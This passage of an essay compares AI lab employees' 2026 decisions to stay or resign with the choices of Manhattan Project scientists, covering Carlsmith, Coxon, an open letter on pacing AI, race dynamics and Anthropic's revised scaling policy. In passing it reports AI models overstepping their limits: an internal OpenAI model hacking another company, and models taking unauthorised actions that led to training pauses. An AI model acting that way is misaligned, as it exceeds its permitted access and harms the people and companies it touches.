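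Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (August 2026) that the bomb's builders had deep concerns almost from the outset but felt impotent because they lacked the authority to limit how others used their work. He sees AI scientists raising similar alarms today. His description fits Bohr, and Wilson some of the time, but not Feynman or the majority whom Rotblat remembered as content to let someone else decide. A reminder may be enough for scientists who have forgotten why they began the work, but those who feel powerless need a way to act.

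Posner also gets the start of the story slightly wrong. He writes that Einstein and Szilárd wrote to Roosevelt to win the war and hasten its end, but they sent the letter in August 1939, before the war had begun.

Jacob Coxon made the most widely read appeal to lab staff on 8 September 2026, when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

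According to Nolan, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are locked in a race because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Only his complaint about OpenAI is close to Feynman's "you stop thinking". His Anthropic colleagues remember their reason for the work every day, and it is why they keep going. They need to ask whether that reason is true, which is the question Ellsberg failed to ask.

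Coxon urged lab researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He said they could keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead, and the Inquirer describes it as a call to rethink their work. Coxon's words support the Inquirer's reading better, because he asked researchers to think again and speak up. Although he had quit himself, he did not tell them to quit.

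Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, although Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon gave no examples of misconduct, named no project to shut down and proposed no legislation. She allows that the lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they need not bring proof either. But a researcher who wanted to act on the appeal would have to decide what to ask for, because "different conditions" could mean anything from outside inspectors to a complete halt. Two years earlier, Saunders had been more specific, asking that people without a financial stake take part in any decision that risked disaster and that the conditions for stopping be put in writing.

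## How employees who stay reply, and where the comparison fails

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. He already held many of the beliefs that Coxon would give, ten months later, as reasons for quitting. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He explained why he was joining anyway in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

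### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying how advanced AI might change the world. His new job was to help design the "model spec" for Anthropic's model Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. He mentions the argument that this work isn't worth doing because most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their spec, and better instructions won't restrain them. He has some sympathy with it, but an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying bad instructions, and he expected the spec to matter in ways he couldn't yet foresee. He had also written about the labs from a distance for years and wanted to see how they really worked.

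He does not think better medicine or economic growth justifies building superintelligence with today's understanding of safety. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway. This is the race argument again, and he warns in a footnote that people can misuse it, for example by adding "I want to be part of the action". Feynman did not join the bomb project for that reason, but it is a fair description of why he kept working on it.

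Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Some people think it does more harm because it speeds up the AI race, but a leading lab can also set industry standards, study the strongest models and publish evidence of danger. However, Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business. He also doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he should work there. By default, a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, but a particular job can work against it.

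Others want people who worry about AI to restrain the labs from outside. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he thinks someone must also use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He grants that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about safety, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. He worried more about losing his freedom to write. Anthropic agreed to review only what he writes about his work there, and he says that if he couldn't write as much as he wants, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

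The objection closest to Feynman's experience is that working at a lab changes what people believe. Carlsmith answers that he had published his main views before joining, and that he would keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something. If he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other lab does, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A commenter asked what conditions would make that a good idea, and Carlsmith's post doesn't give any.

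Carlsmith's post doesn't sound like the work of a man who has stopped thinking, but Feynman was also thinking at the start and stopped only later. The post is valuable mainly because anyone, including Carlsmith, can compare it with what he says in a few years. The early signs are good. In March 2026, while working at Anthropic, he called for much stricter regulation of companies like his employer in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wrote that it seemed reasonable to make it illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear safety standards.

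### Whether people can tell that money does not sway them

Carlsmith's post drew a long argument about equity, the company shares that make up much of a lab employee's pay. One commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking it. The commenter argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't.

Another Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions. They did not notice their shares influencing them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. They thought that friends and colleagues distorted people's judgement far more, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered perhaps ten times as much. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that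 this was a risk and listed several biases they did have, such as enjoying a secure, high-status job and being in the know, but remained quite sure that equity was a tiny part of their bias.

The reader was right about the evidence, because an employee whose shares influenced them without their noticing would give the same report as one whose shares did not. Feynman noticed nothing in May 1945 either. The employee's legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity is better evidence, because other people can check it. But as the employee conceded, money pledged to charity is still a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Another commenter sensibly concluded that if colleagues distort judgement more than money does, a careful person should refuse the equity and also plan how to deal with the colleagues.

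Carlsmith's own reply was more candid about wanting the money. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could do more than bias his beliefs, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. But the sum was large enough that he would not turn it down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He also worried that if only safety staff gave up equity, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it, but he set no date for deciding, which makes this the part of his plan most likely to slip.

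### What staff said in public in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

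The signers included many of the people in charge, among them Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 267 withheld their names. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager there, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others were much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

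The letter shows that many lab employees were thinking about the danger, but not what most of them thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, who thought the letter still played down the danger. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If they disagreed like this about a bridge's safety, he argued, someone would close it immediately, and it would look bad if its engineers opened a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

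Two senior researchers still at Anthropic were blunter when Coxon resigned in September. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Nolan reports. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

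So "you stop thinking" is false as a description of these employees. Critics can answer that someone may think about the danger every day and still only be defending a choice they have already made. A commenter on Carlsmith's post made this point charitably, saying that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival is at stake in a given decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear. Wilson, who called his own meeting's conclusion a rationalisation, would probably have agreed. But if critics dismiss every argument for staying as rationalisation, no employee can ever answer them. A fairer test is whether the employee can name something that would change their mind, and whether they act when it happens.

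### Los Alamos and the labs compared

Germany's surrender removed the enemy that had justified the bomb, and nothing in AI so far matches it. In July 2026 the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which persuaded Mowshowitz that OpenAI might need to halt work and fix its models. The hack was a good occasion to reconsider, but it made the technology look more dangerous and left every competitor in place. An employee who waits for the competition to end before reconsidering may wait until it is too late, so setting a date to reconsider matters more at a lab than it would have at Los Alamos.

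The rivals are also real this time. Germany had no serious bomb programme after 1942, whereas several companies now release powerful models every few months. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), lab leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be needed but that it is too risky for any of them to slow down alone. This makes the race argument stronger than it was in 1944, but not conclusive, because it also depends on what rivals would do if one lab slowed down.

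In his March essay, Carlsmith explains this with made-up numbers for two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the other country does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When your rival is rushing, you should rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and you would rather win. When your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, but here both would keep going slowly if each trusted the other to do so. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare.

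Carlsmith admits that the numbers could be different, and that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. Still, the July letter is evidence that some rivals would prefer to go slowly. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and so did the chief scientists of two competitors. Nobody at Los Alamos had comparable evidence from Germany. Mowshowitz notes that SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, was conspicuously missing. Signers also disagreed about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared an arms race with China, while Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety.

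The comparison fits safety staff poorly, because the scientists at Los Alamos were trying to make a bomb explode, while Hubinger and Carlsmith are trying to keep AI from killing anyone. It fits people in capabilities work better, such as Joseph, or Coxon before he resigned, because they succeed by making the models more powerful. But it still partly applies to safety staff. Carlsmith concedes that his presence may lead outsiders to trust Anthropic more than they should, and having a safety team to point to may make it easier for a company to keep building.

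One resignation probably changes little at a company with thousands of employees, just as Rotblat's changed little at Los Alamos. But lab staff can tell everyone why they left, which Rotblat could not do. Coxon's post prompted Hubinger and Marks to publicly confirm parts of it within about a day. Staff who act together have even more influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter almost at once, although supporting future tools required little of them. The Los Alamos physicists had no vote that could overrule General Groves, but Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that helps govern the company, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of its filing for a stock market listing.

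AI lab employees are freer to leave than Los Alamos scientists were, but they have more money to lose. Rotblat had to get past a security chief and hide his reasons, whereas a lab employee can resign on X. Los Alamos scientists owned no shares in their project. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, and Nolan reported in September that the company might list at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed to begin selling shares to the public as soon as practicable. Many staff therefore gained reasons to reconsider their work in the same year that they gained a chance to become very rich by staying.

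### A worked example

Suppose an engineer named Nora joined Anthropic in 2025 because it was more careful than its rivals and because it would stop if the danger grew. On 5 January 2026, she writes down these two reasons separately.

| Reason | Fact it rests on | What would overturn it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would stop if the danger grew | Its safety policy commits it to pause if adequate safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic drops the commitment, or passes a danger threshold and carries on without the safeguards | 1 July 2026, or within two weeks of any change to the policy |
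| Anthropic is more careful than its rivals | It accepts costs for safety that they do not | A rival accepts equal or greater costs, or outside reviewers find Anthropic's safety case weak | The same |

She has to review the first reason after only seven weeks. On 24 February Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

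In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an insider defends the change by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, the promise Nora recorded was less firm than she thought, and she should have copied out the exceptions with it. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Nora was one of them. Even if the insider is right about the wording, she would still have lost her first reason.

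Her second reason is harder to judge. On 8 May METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. That meets her condition as written, but she worded it badly, because a weak safety case at Anthropic doesn't show that OpenAI or Google has a better one. She would have to read theirs as well. Nolan reports that over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. This suggests that Anthropic can still stop for a while without a written pledge, but also that OpenAI can, which makes Anthropic look less special.

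The policy also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0 and a week after Nora's scheduled review. By her own rule, she therefore has to look again within two weeks. She sets the next review for the end of November.

Nora would have plenty to consider by then. On 5 November METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current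 models. The company now expected the kind of acceleration that its policy treats as dangerous, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing it would not slow down on its own. Nora would still have to find out from colleagues whether it had the right safeguards.

If Nora took the job only because Anthropic would stop by itself, she should now leave, or at least move out of capabilities work. A colleague who wrote the same note might reasonably stay. He could decide that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse, and that what matters is whether Anthropic would join an agreement to slow down. Some evidence suggests it would. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter in July. But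 this is a new reason, as Japan was for the physicists who stayed after May 1945, and it needs its own row in the table. He might write that he will leave if Anthropic lobbies against such an agreement, or refuses one that its main rivals have accepted. If he only crosses out the first row and goes back to work, he will have done much the same as Feynman, though with a written record of it.

Real employees have also made different choices based on the same facts. Akrolsmir's copy of the July letter lists Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith as Anthropic employees. Six weeks later Coxon resigned, and Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger but stayed in his own job.
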